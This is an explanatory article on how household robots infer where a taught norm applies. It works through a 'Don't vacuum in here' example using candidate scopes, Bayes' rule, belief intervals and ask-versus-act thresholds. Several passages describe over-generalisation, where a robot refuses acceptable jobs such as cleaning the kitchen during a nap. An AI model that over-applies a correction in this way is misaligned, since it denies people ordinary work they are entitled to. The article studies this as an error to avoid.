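# How Robots Ask Questions to Learn Where a Taught Norm Applies

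## Why one correction does not settle where a norm applies

A household robot learns much of what it may and may not do from the people who live with it. They often teach it through a *correction*, an objection to something the robot has done or is doing, with or without a reason. From the correction, the robot should learn a *norm*, a rule that forbids, permits or requires an action in certain circumstances. But people who object tend to name the action and leave out most of the circumstances, so the robot has to infer, guess or ask where the rule applies.

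### The parts of a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Waiting in line to order coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a common taste. A home is a tiny community where one parent's word may be enough to create a norm, so the action and its context are the parts of the definition that matter for a vacuum cleaner.

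Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write that half as a formula. In its simplest form it reads:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A)

A is the action, the Cs are conditions on the situation, and D is one of three labels: obligatory, forbidden or permissible. When all the conditions hold, the label applies to the action. The *scope* of the norm is the set of situations in which the conditions hold.

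They also attach an interval between 0 and 1 to each norm. Its position shows how far the evidence supports the norm, and a wider interval means there is less evidence. In their library example, the ban on yelling gets [0.9, 1] and a supposed ban on talking gets [0.3, 0.6]. After one correction, a robot would have a narrow interval for the situation it was just in and wide ones for nearly everything else.

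A correction usually supplies D and A but leaves the Cs open. Many Cs are possible. Malle and colleagues list the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. They add that when people teach norms by instruction, the context and the action "will always be underspecified". For example, a ban on vacuuming may or may not cover a floor polisher. The example below holds the action fixed and varies only the circumstances.

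### Four readings of "Don't vacuum in here"

A robot is vacuuming the nursery while the baby sleeps. A parent comes to the door and says, "Don't vacuum in here." The robot should obviously stop. What it should do tomorrow is less obvious, because at least four *candidate scopes*, meaning possible scopes that fit everything the parent has said so far, are open:

- H1: never in this room
- H2: never in any bedroom (the nursery counts as one)
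- H3: never in a room where someone is asleep
- H4: nowhere in the home while anyone is asleep

Under all four scopes, the norm forbids what the robot was just doing, so the correction doesn't show which scope is meant. The word "here" helps less than it seems to, because it could mean the nursery itself, bedrooms in general, or wherever a baby is sleeping. The four scopes lead to different behavior only in later situations.

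| Later situation | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery, nobody asleep anywhere in the home | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Parents' bedroom, nobody asleep anywhere in the home | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Living room, a grandparent asleep on the sofa | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Kitchen, the baby asleep in the nursery | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

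Every pair of scopes differs in at least one row. H1 and H2 differ only for the other bedrooms, and H3 and H4 differ only for rooms where no one is sleeping while someone sleeps elsewhere. The empty nursery in the first row separates H1 and H2, which depend on the room, from H3 and H4, which depend on whether someone is asleep.

H2 forbids everything that H1 forbids and more, and H4 extends H3 in the same way. So if the parent meant H1, no number of rebukes can rule out H2. To rule it out, the robot needs some sign that vacuuming another bedroom is fine.

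The same difficulty arises with robots other than vacuum cleaners. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots that learn unstated local requirements, describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." This could mean that drinks should stay away from the laptop or that they should stay away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the first rule would allow the glass in its original spot and the second would still forbid it, even though the household's wishes have not changed. The paper uses "reach" to mean the set of situations a correction should govern, which is the same as its scope.

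### Too wide and too narrow

Suppose the parent meant H3. A robot that settles on H4 will refuse to clean the kitchen during every nap. This is *over-generalisation*, which means applying a norm where the person did not intend it, so that the robot refuses acceptable actions. The opposite error, *under-generalisation*, is failing to apply a norm where the person did intend it, so that the robot repeats the offence elsewhere. One wrong guess can produce both errors. A robot that settles on H1 will leave the nursery dirty all day and will also vacuum near the grandparent asleep on the sofa.

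Some of these errors are easier to discover than others. When the grandparent wakes up and complains, the robot learns that H1 was wrong. When the robot needlessly refrains from vacuuming the kitchen, nobody complains, at least for a while, because it has done nothing they could object to. In the formal setting of Zhang and colleagues, the person judges only the action the robot completed, so a robot that does nothing receives no verdict. The robot can't rely on praise for this information either. Malle and colleagues point out that people who comply with a prohibition typically show no behaviour to observe, and that people are rarely praised for complying, for example by not cheating on a test.

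The same pattern appears in human learning. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the "hot stove effect", in which learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, because they keep trying what they think is good and avoid what they think is bad. Rich and Gureckis ran an experiment in 2018 that shows how this can lead people to learn too broad a rule, and Li, Gureckis and Hayes repeated and extended it in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021). Participants decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees that varied in four features. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point and approaching a dangerous one lost three. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body. When participants saw the outcome only for bees they approached, fewer than a quarter in the 2018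 experiment learned the combination. Most avoided every bee with one of the two features, so they passed up a third of the friendly bees and never learned that those bees were friendly.

In the 2021 repetition, people who also saw the outcomes of bees they had avoided had about four times the odds of using the full rule rather than the one-feature rule by the final test. The trap weakened considerably when most bees took points away instead of earning them, so it isn't inevitable. Still, a robot that avoids the nursery at all hours, when the parent cared only about sleepers, is in much the same position as someone who avoids every six-legged bee.

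Watching other people helps current AI models learn a norm less than one would hope. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models into a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm, where violators received a visible penalty. Each model had 200 steps to work out the norm by moving around and observing, and it could not ask questions. Claude Opus 5 did best, finishing its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes on familiar layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so finding the norm was harder for it than obeying it.

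In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief even after observing 173 moves by other agents that broke the supposed rule without penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty for a move of its own. A robot vacuum would usually have even less evidence, since the house has no second one for it to observe.

Giving each correction more weight does not help either. *RLVF* (2024), a study of language models that learn from verbal feedback, reports that with the methods then in use, the better a model followed feedback where it applied, the more it also followed it where it did not. A new training method sharply reduced this spill-over with a small loss of compliance, so the trade-off is not fixed. But that method requires some indication of where the feedback applies, which the parent at the nursery door has not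 given.

### How far people's norms depend on context

People name mostly different permissions for different settings, so a robot that always takes the widest reading of a correction risks applying it where it doesn't hold. Sarathy and colleagues tested how closely norms are tied to particular settings by showing 100 people photographs from a set of eight everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave and a jogging path. Each participant had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is allowed to do there. Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do, but the published results concern permissions. Agreement on the central items was high, with 84% mentioning reading in the library and 87% mentioning walking on the jogging path. The lists of the top seven answers for each scene had 56 entries in total, and only five appeared for more than one scene.

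These lists may exaggerate how specific norms are to each scene, because people list only what comes to mind. Washing hands may be perfectly all right in a library, even though nobody thinks to mention it. A second experiment, with 360 participants, addressed this by having people judge 14 actions for each scene, one at a time: seven that the earlier group had often listed for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. They accepted the scene's own actions 97.2% of the time and the borrowed ones 66.1% of the time. In the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. People thus rejected actions that others had listed as allowed elsewhere about a third of the time, but they accepted them the other two thirds, so the results don't show that every norm applies in only one setting.

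A correction is usually a prohibition, though, and prohibitions seem to apply in more scenes than prescriptions (things one is supposed to do). Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, ran the listing task with 80 people and compared the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes. They found that 87.5% of the prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with only 46% of the prohibitions. The average prohibition also appeared in about one of the seven other scenes. When people judged ready-made lists, they distinguished a scene's own prohibitions from those of other scenes less clearly than they did with prescriptions.

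Neither "only here" nor "everywhere" is a good default for the vacuum cleaner, because many prohibitions carry over to other places, but most carry over to only a few. The experiments also compared very different scenes, such as a cave and a boardroom. They did not compare the same room at different hours, which is the kind of difference that the choice between H1 and H3 depends on. Malle and colleagues allow for such differences in their robot design, where a nursing robot starts with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learns that it should answer when the patient asks a question. However, their design is a proposal for storing these distinctions, and people would still have to teach them to the robot.

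### The purpose behind the norm

Perhaps the robot should pay less attention to rooms and hours than to what the parent is trying to protect. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a norm's purpose governs where it applies, and that competent people routinely rely on that purpose. For example, people who stop at red lights do not wait forever at a broken one. If a moderator tells a frequent interrupter to stop talking so that somebody else can finish, and the interrupter later responds to an invitation to speak by shaking his head with his lips shut, he is following the words of the request but missing its purpose.

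A rebuke pairs an action with disapproval, but Arnold and Scheutz observe that this need not explain why the norm held in one case and not in another. More rebukes may not help much either, because the situations that fall under a norm need not share any visible feature. Their example is asking for directions, which may happen in a car park, in a hotel lobby or over the phone. These situations have little in common except that one person wants to know the way and another might know it. Ideally, they say, instruction would teach a learner which feature of an action in its context was wrong and which features were acceptable. They also suggest that the agent might ask what makes something a context of the relevant kind.

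This argument rests on hypothetical cases rather than an experiment, but it fits the nursery example. Suppose the robot asks why, and the parent says, "Because the baby's asleep." That answer rules out both H1 and H2. It also helps the robot in situations that no list of rooms would cover, such as deciding what to do when a glass breaks on the nursery floor during a nap. If the parent says instead that the vacuum is ruining the wool rug, the robot learns that none of its four hypotheses had the right scope.

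A reason does not always settle where a norm applies, however. "Because the baby's asleep" is consistent with both H3 and H4, and whether the kitchen is off limits during a nap depends on how far the noise carries and how lightly this baby sleeps. To find out, the robot has to ask a "where" question. But if the parent agrees that the kitchen is fine right now, that rules out H4 and leaves H1, H2 and H3, and the robot has learned nothing more about the norm's purpose. Arnold and Scheutz also worry that people can appeal to purposes in bad faith to talk a robot out of a norm.

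Sometimes the person gives the reason unprompted. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which conveys what matters (the laptop) and why (spills damage it). The system it describes, FLEX, has a language model guess the intent behind the sentence and widen "laptop" to electronics in general, without checking the guess with the speaker. That is probably fine for a laptop and a cup of coffee. "Don't vacuum in here" gives the model much less information, because the speaker mentions neither the baby nor the noise.

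### What the robot has to do

At the nursery door, the robot needs to list the scopes that fit what the parent has said and estimate how probable each one is. It has to consider how bad each kind of error would be and decide whether to interrupt with a question, act on its best guess, or *hold off*, which means neither performing the doubtful action nor asking about it. If it asks, it needs a *clarification question*, one whose answer rules out some candidate scopes or makes them less likely. "May I vacuum the nursery now?" would not help, because the answer is no under all four scopes. "May I vacuum the kitchen now?" would at least separate H4 from the rest. The robot also has to word the question so that a tired parent can answer it in passing, and then use the reply, which may be only "not now", to shorten the list.

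## From a correction to a weighted list of possible scopes

After hearing "Don't vacuum in here", the robot can keep all four possible scopes and give each a probability. It can then adjust the probabilities whenever somebody objects to something, permits something or gives a reason.

### Ranking the scopes with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to make these adjustments. For a scope H and a remark by the parent, it reads:

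P(H | remark) = P(remark | H) × P(H) ÷ Σ P(remark | H′) × P(H′)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the scope before the parent spoke. P(remark | H) is the *likelihood*, the chance that a parent with that scope in mind would make that remark. The sum runs over every scope H′ on the list, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the parent had only said "No." A parent who meant any of H1, H2, H3 or H4 would object to vacuuming the nursery during a nap. If the objection is equally likely under all four, the likelihood cancels out, and scopes that began at 0.25 each stay at 0.25. The "no" does rule out scopes that allow what the robot was doing, such as "never in the kitchen", because a parent who meant that would have had no reason to object.

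The narrow scopes gain no extra weight from the objection having come only in the nursery, because the robot picked the time and place and the parent only reacted. They would gain weight if the parent had picked the nursery as an example to teach from, since a parent with a house-wide ban in mind could have picked many other examples.

The wording makes some scopes more likely than others. A parent who means only this room would naturally say "in here", while one who means every bedroom would more likely mention bedrooms. A parent thinking of the sleeping baby might say either "in here" or "while she's asleep". The table illustrates this with invented but plausible numbers.

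| Scope | Prior | Chance of saying "in here" | Prior × chance | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: never in this room | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| H2: never in any bedroom | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| H3: never where someone is asleep | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| H4: nowhere while anyone is asleep | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The chances in the third column don't have to add up to 1, because each applies to a different imagined parent. The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column.

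To estimate the chance that the norm forbids a later job, the robot adds up the probabilities of the scopes that forbid it. For vacuuming, the chance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in the empty nursery, 0.1 in the parents' bedroom with nobody asleep, 0.5 in the living room with a grandparent asleep on the sofa, and 0.2 in the kitchen during the baby's nap. H1 is the most probable scope, but a robot that acted on H1 alone would vacuum the living room while the grandparent slept, despite a 0.5 chance of breaking the norm.

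These results depend on the likelihoods and on the choice of equal priors. If a parent who meant H3 would say "in here" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, H1 and H3 would tie for first place. A robot that knew the baby woke at every noise would have reason to give H3 and H4 higher priors.

### Intervals that show missing evidence

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there is hardly any. The robot's 0.5 for the empty nursery comes from one sentence and some guesses. It would also be 0.5 if the robot had seen twenty people vacuum there and the parent had scolded ten of them.

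Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, keep these cases apart with the intervals described earlier, which they take from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower end of the interval, called *belief*, is the total support for the norm. The upper end, *plausibility*, is 1 minus the total support for its opposite. A norm with no evidence either way gets [0, 1]. Each observation then moves both ends:

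new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the observation

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ sum to 1 and set how much the robot relies on its earlier information and its latest observation.

The norm "no vacuuming in the nursery while the baby sleeps there" starts at [0, 1]. The parent's correction fully supports it, so both "given the observation" terms are 1. A parent has authority in the house, so we set p₂ to 0.8. The new belief is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the new plausibility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, so the new interval is [0.8, 1].

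A week later, a visiting cousin vacuums the nursery during a nap and nobody minds. That counts against the norm, so both terms are 0, but the cousin deserves less weight, say 0.2. The interval becomes [0.64, 0.8]. The midpoint drops from 0.9 to 0.72, but the interval narrows because the robot has more evidence, even though that evidence conflicts. The norm "no vacuuming in the nursery when it is empty" is still at [0, 1]. Its midpoint is 0.5, the same as the Bayesian answer, but the width shows that the robot has no direct evidence about it.

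The method depends on the robot knowing which situation it is in. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that walked from a library into a boardroom and learned what people may do in each, using survey answers as observations. One agent always knew where it was. Its interval for talking in the library, which 42% of survey participants had allowed, was [0.27, 0.64]. Its interval for using computers in the boardroom, for which it had no data, was [0, 1]. The other agent was unsure of its location near the doorway and counted what it observed there as evidence about both rooms. Its interval for talking in the library was narrower, [0.57, 0.78], and excluded the surveyed 42%. A vacuum cleaner that can't tell whether the baby is asleep could likewise become confident about the wrong situation.

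The larger drawback for questions of scope is that each interval applies to only one action in one predefined context. The correction in the nursery therefore leaves the interval for the grandparent's living room at [0, 1], however similar the two situations are. With a list of scopes, the correction also informs the robot about the living room, because H3 and H4 cover both rooms.

The robot could also apply the intervals to the scopes themselves. A bare "no" would then support the four scopes as a group, without dividing the support among them, so each one alone would stay at [0, 1]. If the parent added "because the baby's asleep", H1 and H2 would fall to [0, 0], the pair "H3 or H4" would get [1, 1], and H3 and H4 would each stay at [0, 1]. The robot would not have to invent equal priors, but it would have no single number on which to base a decision about the kitchen.

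### What a correction reveals about its own meaning

A robot can sometimes work out which reading a speaker meant just from the fact that the speaker was correcting something. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) built a simulated learner that does this, described in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*. The learner must stack ten coloured blocks into a tower, but it starts without knowing the rules for stacking them or the colour words. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks."

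This sentence has two readings:

- Every red block must sit on a blue block. This constrains the red blocks, and anything may go on top of a blue one.
- Every blue block must have a red block on it. This constrains the blue blocks, and a red one may sit anywhere.

The readings allow different towers. A tower with more blue blocks than red ones can satisfy the rule about red blocks but not the rule about blue blocks.

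The teacher was correcting the last move, so that move must have broken the intended rule. When the teacher points at the tower, the intended rule is the one about red blocks if the learner had just put a red block on a yellow one, and the one about blue blocks if it had put a yellow block on a blue one. The inference is reversed when the teacher points at a block on the table that no longer has anywhere to go. For example, putting a yellow block on a blue one may have used up the last place for a red block, which breaks the rule about red blocks.

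The learner sees only colour values and has to guess which of them count as red or blue, so it reasons about the colours and the rule together. Suppose the teacher points at the tower, and the learner is 80% sure that the top block is red and 60% sure that the one below is blue. The tower breaks the rule about red blocks if a red block is on a non-blue one, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. It breaks the rule about blue blocks if a non-red block is on a blue one, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With equal priors, the probability that the teacher means the rule about red blocks is 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73.

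Appelgren and Lascarides (2020) describe the fuller version of the system in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*. In this version, the learner accepts a reading only if the reading's probability exceeds 0.7. Otherwise it asks a yes-or-no question such as "is the block I just placed red?" If the learner had been 70% sure of the red block instead of 80%, the probability would have been about 0.61 and it would have asked. It also asks when the colour words are new to it, since both readings are then equally likely. The question is easy to answer because it is about a block rather than the rule, and either answer settles the reading and teaches the learner something about the colour.

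The 2020 experiments compared this learner with one that heard only "no" and saw where the teacher pointed, and with one that forgot everything between building problems. Each figure is the average number of mistakes over a run of 50 problems.

| Hidden rules | Uses the words | Hears only "no" | Forgets between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour-on-colour rule and one limit on a colour | 15.1 | 75.1 | 200.4 |
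| Two colour-on-colour rules | 25.7 | 100.0 | 241.8 |
| Three colour-on-colour rules | 38 | 126 | 288 |

The words reduced mistakes by roughly 70 to 80% compared with "no" and pointing. They also kept the learned rules compact. In the 2019 experiments, the learner that ignored the words had 25 rules about unnamed colours, while the learner that used them had one readable rule. In the same study, the advantage shrank when three rules had no colour in common, because the learner then had more colour words to learn.

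The learner that heard only "no" chose between readings by deliberately making a move that would violate one of them and seeing whether the teacher objected. In the nursery, the robot would vacuum the empty room to see whether the parent complains. This would separate H1 and H2 from H3 and H4, but the parent might reasonably think the robot had ignored the correction.

Both versions assume that the teacher is always truthful and always objects immediately. More importantly for the nursery, the method works only when the readings disagree about the move that drew the correction, but H1 to H4 agree about that move.

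*Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) studies a case much closer to this one. A learner performs an action on a red square, and the teacher says, "No, do it quickly." The rule could apply to red things, to squares, or only to red squares, and one correction cannot show which. For each possible rule, the learner counts the evidence for it (α) and against it (β), and takes α ÷ (α + β) as its probability. If both counts start at one, the correction raises the probability of each rule to 2/3. If the learner then acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the probability of the rule about red things drops to 1/2 and the other two don't change. The learner could have asked, as the paper notes, but the researchers had it wait for more evidence. In a home, that would mean waiting for more mistakes or permissions.

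Silence can also be evidence. When the 2020 learner treated an uncorrected move as an approved one, its mistakes fell from 38.3 to 35.5 with three rules, and from 17.7 to 12.8 when both readings of the same sentence were in force at once. Appelgren and Lascarides point out that silence is harder to interpret with real people, who may be slow to react or not paying attention. If the robot vacuums the kitchen during a nap and hears no complaint, H4 should lose probability only to the extent that the parent would have noticed and said something.

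### Where the candidates come from

Bayes' rule can only reweight scopes that are already on the list. One way to produce the list is to write a grammar, which is a set of conditions and ways of combining them. In the nursery example, the norm could apply in this room, in any bedroom or anywhere, and it could apply always, while someone is asleep in the room, or while someone is asleep in the home. That gives nine combinations, all of which forbid what the robot was doing. H1 to H4 are four of them. Adding a third condition with three settings would make 27.

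A learner can handle many candidate rules. Zhang and colleagues keep weights on the roughly 1,800 rules per site that their hand-written grammar generates. The difficulty is that someone has to think of the right conditions in advance. The block-stacking learner partly avoids this by making new candidates whenever it hears a new colour word, but the forms of its rules are fixed.

A robot can also build rules from examples. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns rules such as "forbid throwing away anything that someone owns". When a person forbids an action on some object, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions until the rule no longer covers objects on which people have allowed the action. When a person allows something that an existing rule forbids,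 the system adds an exception to the rule. Without permissions, nothing in the examples leads the system to narrow a rule.

In a simulation with 20 blocks and three hidden rules, the learned rules correctly predicted 99.5% of what was allowed and forbidden when the system had examples for every block. With examples for half the blocks they predicted 94.5%, and with a quarter 78.7%. Assuming that everything is allowed would have scored 58.3%. With few examples, the learned rules tended to mean something quite different from the real ones, because many rules fit a small set of examples. A robot with one correction and no permissions has even less evidence for choosing among them.

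People also state rules directly. To interpret these rules, Tan and colleagues rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and keep to what is relevant. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", because the context fills that in. But they hardly ever mean "Don't touch anyone's stuff", since they would have said so. The system therefore narrows a stated rule to fit earlier examples but does not widen it. By the same reasoning, a parent who meant all the bedrooms would probably have said so, which is why H2 gets a likelihood of only 0.2.

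FLEX, the system that turned "my laptop" into electronics in general, produces a single answer instead of a weighted list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* starts from Bayes' rule, defining the goal as finding the set of features that would best explain what the person said, but FLEX does not calculate the probabilities. A language model adds any feature that the correction mentions and the robot lacks, broadens features to match the likely intent, and removes the ones that no longer matter. In the nursery example, a single answer would leave out that H1 is only slightly more likely than H3, which the robot needs to know when deciding whether to ask.

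The widening worked well in tests. In simulated navigation tasks where broadening a feature was the only change needed, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible route, and the three alternatives scored between 0.59 and 0.72. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated it better at understanding their intent than the two systems they compared it with. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to convey, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and common sense would suggest most of these anyway. FLEX used GPT-4o, and newer models are much better, but even they would have no basis for inferring that this family minds vacuuming in the nursery because of the wool rug. The paper warns that common-sense reasoning fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

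This raises the worry that a language model will follow custom even when the household has a different rule. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested this with a simulated household robot and a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. They reversed the norm in 11 episodes that depend on a household norm, so that, for example, the robot had to serve children before elders. Seven leading models attempted both versions. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed an episode under the original norm, it also passed under the reversed one.

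So current models do follow an unusual house rule when given it, at least for one family's holiday customs. The other 20 of the 77 combinations of model and episode failed under the original norm, so stating a rule does not guarantee good behaviour. The experiment also supplied the rules explicitly, which the parent at the nursery door has not done. Once the robot knows the scope, writing it down for the model to read looks like a good way to keep the model following it. Until then, the model has to guess from what most families would want, which is a sensible source of candidate scopes and priors but weak evidence about this family.

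### When the right scope is not on the list

The probabilities on the list add up to 1 whether or not the list includes the right scope. If it doesn't, the robot becomes more and more confident in whichever wrong scope fits best.

Suppose the parent objects one evening when the robot vacuums the hall and nobody in the home is asleep. H1 to H4 all allow vacuuming then. If each gives an objection zero probability, Bayes' rule divides by zero. It is safer to assume that people occasionally object for reasons no scope explains, say with probability 0.05. The likelihood is then 0.05 under every scope, so the probabilities stay at 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The robot can't tell from these probabilities that every scope on the list predicted the objection badly. It can tell from the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is only 0.05.

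Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot arm that watches for this kind of sign. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance to the table. It models the person's push u as:

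P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of u under θ)

Here θ is one of the robot's hypotheses about what the person wants. The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that hypothesis, from 0 if they act at random to a very large value if they act perfectly. Robots usually treat β as fixed, but this one estimates it along with θ. If β is low for every hypothesis, the robot concludes that none of them explains the push.

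The robot can then learn less from that push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper by four of the same five researchers, found that this significantly reduced unintended learning from corrections unrelated to the robot's hypotheses and preserved performance when the corrections were relevant. But learning less doesn't give the robot the hypothesis it is missing.

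A simple version for a list of scopes is to add an entry called "something else". If the robot gave this entry a 5% probability and assumed a 50% chance of an objection if it were correct, the complaint in the hall would raise the entry's probability to about 34%, which would be a good reason to ask an open question. Zhang and colleagues go further and run a separate learner for requirements outside their grammar.

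However, the list may be fine and the robot's facts wrong. For example, its sensors may have missed somebody asleep behind a door. Tan and colleagues face the same choice when a person forbids their robot to throw away an object it had treated as unowned. The object may have an owner, or there may be a rule the robot hasn't learned. Their system looks for a new rule only if more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions people have given it conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it revises its estimate of who owns what. They describe this threshold as a stopgap because they lack a principled prior over rules.

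A missing scope is hardest to spot when each piece of evidence fits something on the list. Suppose the parent meant "not in the nursery while the baby is asleep in it", one of the nine combinations that the list of four leaves out. The original correction fits H1 to H4. If the parent later allows vacuuming in the empty nursery, that rules out H1 and H2 and makes H3 and H4 look more likely. The last scope on the list is ruled out only when someone also allows vacuuming in the living room around the sleeping grandparent.

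Bobu and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own method. When a robot lacks the right hypothesis, it can mistake the mismatch for slight noise in what the person did, and a richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely. They say the remedy is a lot more human input, until no hypothesis can explain all of it. The vacuum cleaner needs permissions from two quite different situations, and it will get neither permission if it holds off in both.

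## Deciding whether to ask, act or hold off

The baby is asleep in the nursery, and the robot wants to vacuum the living room, where nobody is sleeping. Of the four scopes on its list, only H4 (nowhere while anyone is asleep) forbids this, and H4 has a probability of 0.2. The robot can start vacuuming, ask the parent first, or hold off. The choice depends on that probability, how bad a violation would be, and how much a question would bother the parent.

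### Comparing the three choices

Suppose an allowed clean is worth 1 point and a violation costs 5, since a woken baby is much worse than a dusty floor. Holding off is worth 0. A question costs 0.3 for the interruption, and we assume the parent answers it correctly. The three choices then have these expected values:

- Act: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2
- Ask: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.5
- Hold off: 0

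So the robot should ask. If it can't ask, it should hold off, even though the job is probably fine. The *value of information* is how much better the robot's next decisions will be on average if it asks, before subtracting the penalty for asking. Here it is 0.8, because the robot expects 0.8 with an answer and 0 without one. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people use much the same quantity, asking when their best available action risks turning out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything.

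The same calculation works for any probability p that the norm forbids the job. Acting is worth 1 − 6p, asking is worth 0.7 − p, and holding off is worth 0. Asking beats acting when p is above 0.06 and beats holding off when p is below 0.7. The range between these values, in which the robot asks, is called an *uncertainty band*. The robot acts when p is below the band and holds off when p is above it.

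The value of information peaks at about 0.83 when p = 1/6, where acting and holding off are equally good. The robot is most uncertain at p = 0.5, but a question is worth only 0.5 there. The robot would hold off without asking, so the question helps only in the half of cases where the answer is yes.

The other jobs from the previous section have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so they all fall inside the band too. If the robot considered each job separately, it would ask about every one, which would soon become tiresome. But the answer about one job can also settle another. If the parent says the living room is fine, that rules out H4, and the robot can vacuum the kitchen during the nap without asking again. One question that settles both rooms is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the robot also has to consider which question to ask.

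### What moves the band

If a violation costs L, a question costs c and an allowed clean is still worth 1, the robot should ask when:

c ÷ L < p < 1 − c

The robot asks when its estimate of the probability that the norm applies falls within a certain band. If a violation would be more harmful, the bottom of the band drops and the top stays the same, so the robot asks at lower probabilities than before. A more burdensome question narrows the band from both ends.

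| Cost of a violation | Cost of a question | Ask when p is between | Best choice for the living room (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.06 and 0.7 | ask |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.015 and 0.7 | ask |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | act |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.9 | ask |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.12 and 0.4 | ask |
| 5 | 0.9 | never | hold off |

If the penalty is 5 for a violation and more than 5/6 for asking a question, the robot never asks. It acts when p is below 1/6 and holds off otherwise.

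The penalty a robot assigns to asking a question can change within minutes. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot's penalty for interrupting is high immediately after it asks something, then falls steadily to a minimum. If our robot did this and the penalty jumped to 0.9, it would leave the living room for now and ask later. Researchers have also measured how much interruptions bother people, and those measurements are a better basis for the penalty than an invented number. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes how an agent with several tasks and one person to consult can do other work until that person replies, so a vacuum cleaner could empty its bin while it waits.

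This section has so far assumed that the parent always answers clearly and correctly. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption for a robot that must diagnose its own failure and then repair it. In its worked example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected total penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59% when the penalty for the question itself is 3, and 24% when it is 6. When it is 10, the robot should never ask. These thresholds apply to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot below the break-even accuracy should ask even if a better diagnostic program exists elsewhere.

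Sometimes the robot can look instead of asking. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, study simulated household agents that receive corrections that may be false, such as a claim that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. In one case, accepting or rejecting the claim without checking has an expected loss of 0.5, while asking the speaker has a penalty of 0.25 and opening the cabinet has a penalty of 0.10, so the agent opens the cabinet. Likewise, a robot that doesn't know whether the baby is asleep should check the baby monitor before bothering the parent, but it can't learn from any sensor whether the parent meant H3 or H4.

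### Fixed bands and conformal prediction

Instead of calculating gains and losses, a designer can have the robot ask whenever p is between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. This rule is easy to build and explain, but any fixed band assumes particular gains and losses, even if the designer hasn't considered them. The table shows that 0.3 to 0.7 is the right band when a violation loses 1 point, no more than a clean earns. If a violation loses 5 points, a robot using this band would vacuum the living room at p = 0.2 and lose 0.2 points on average.

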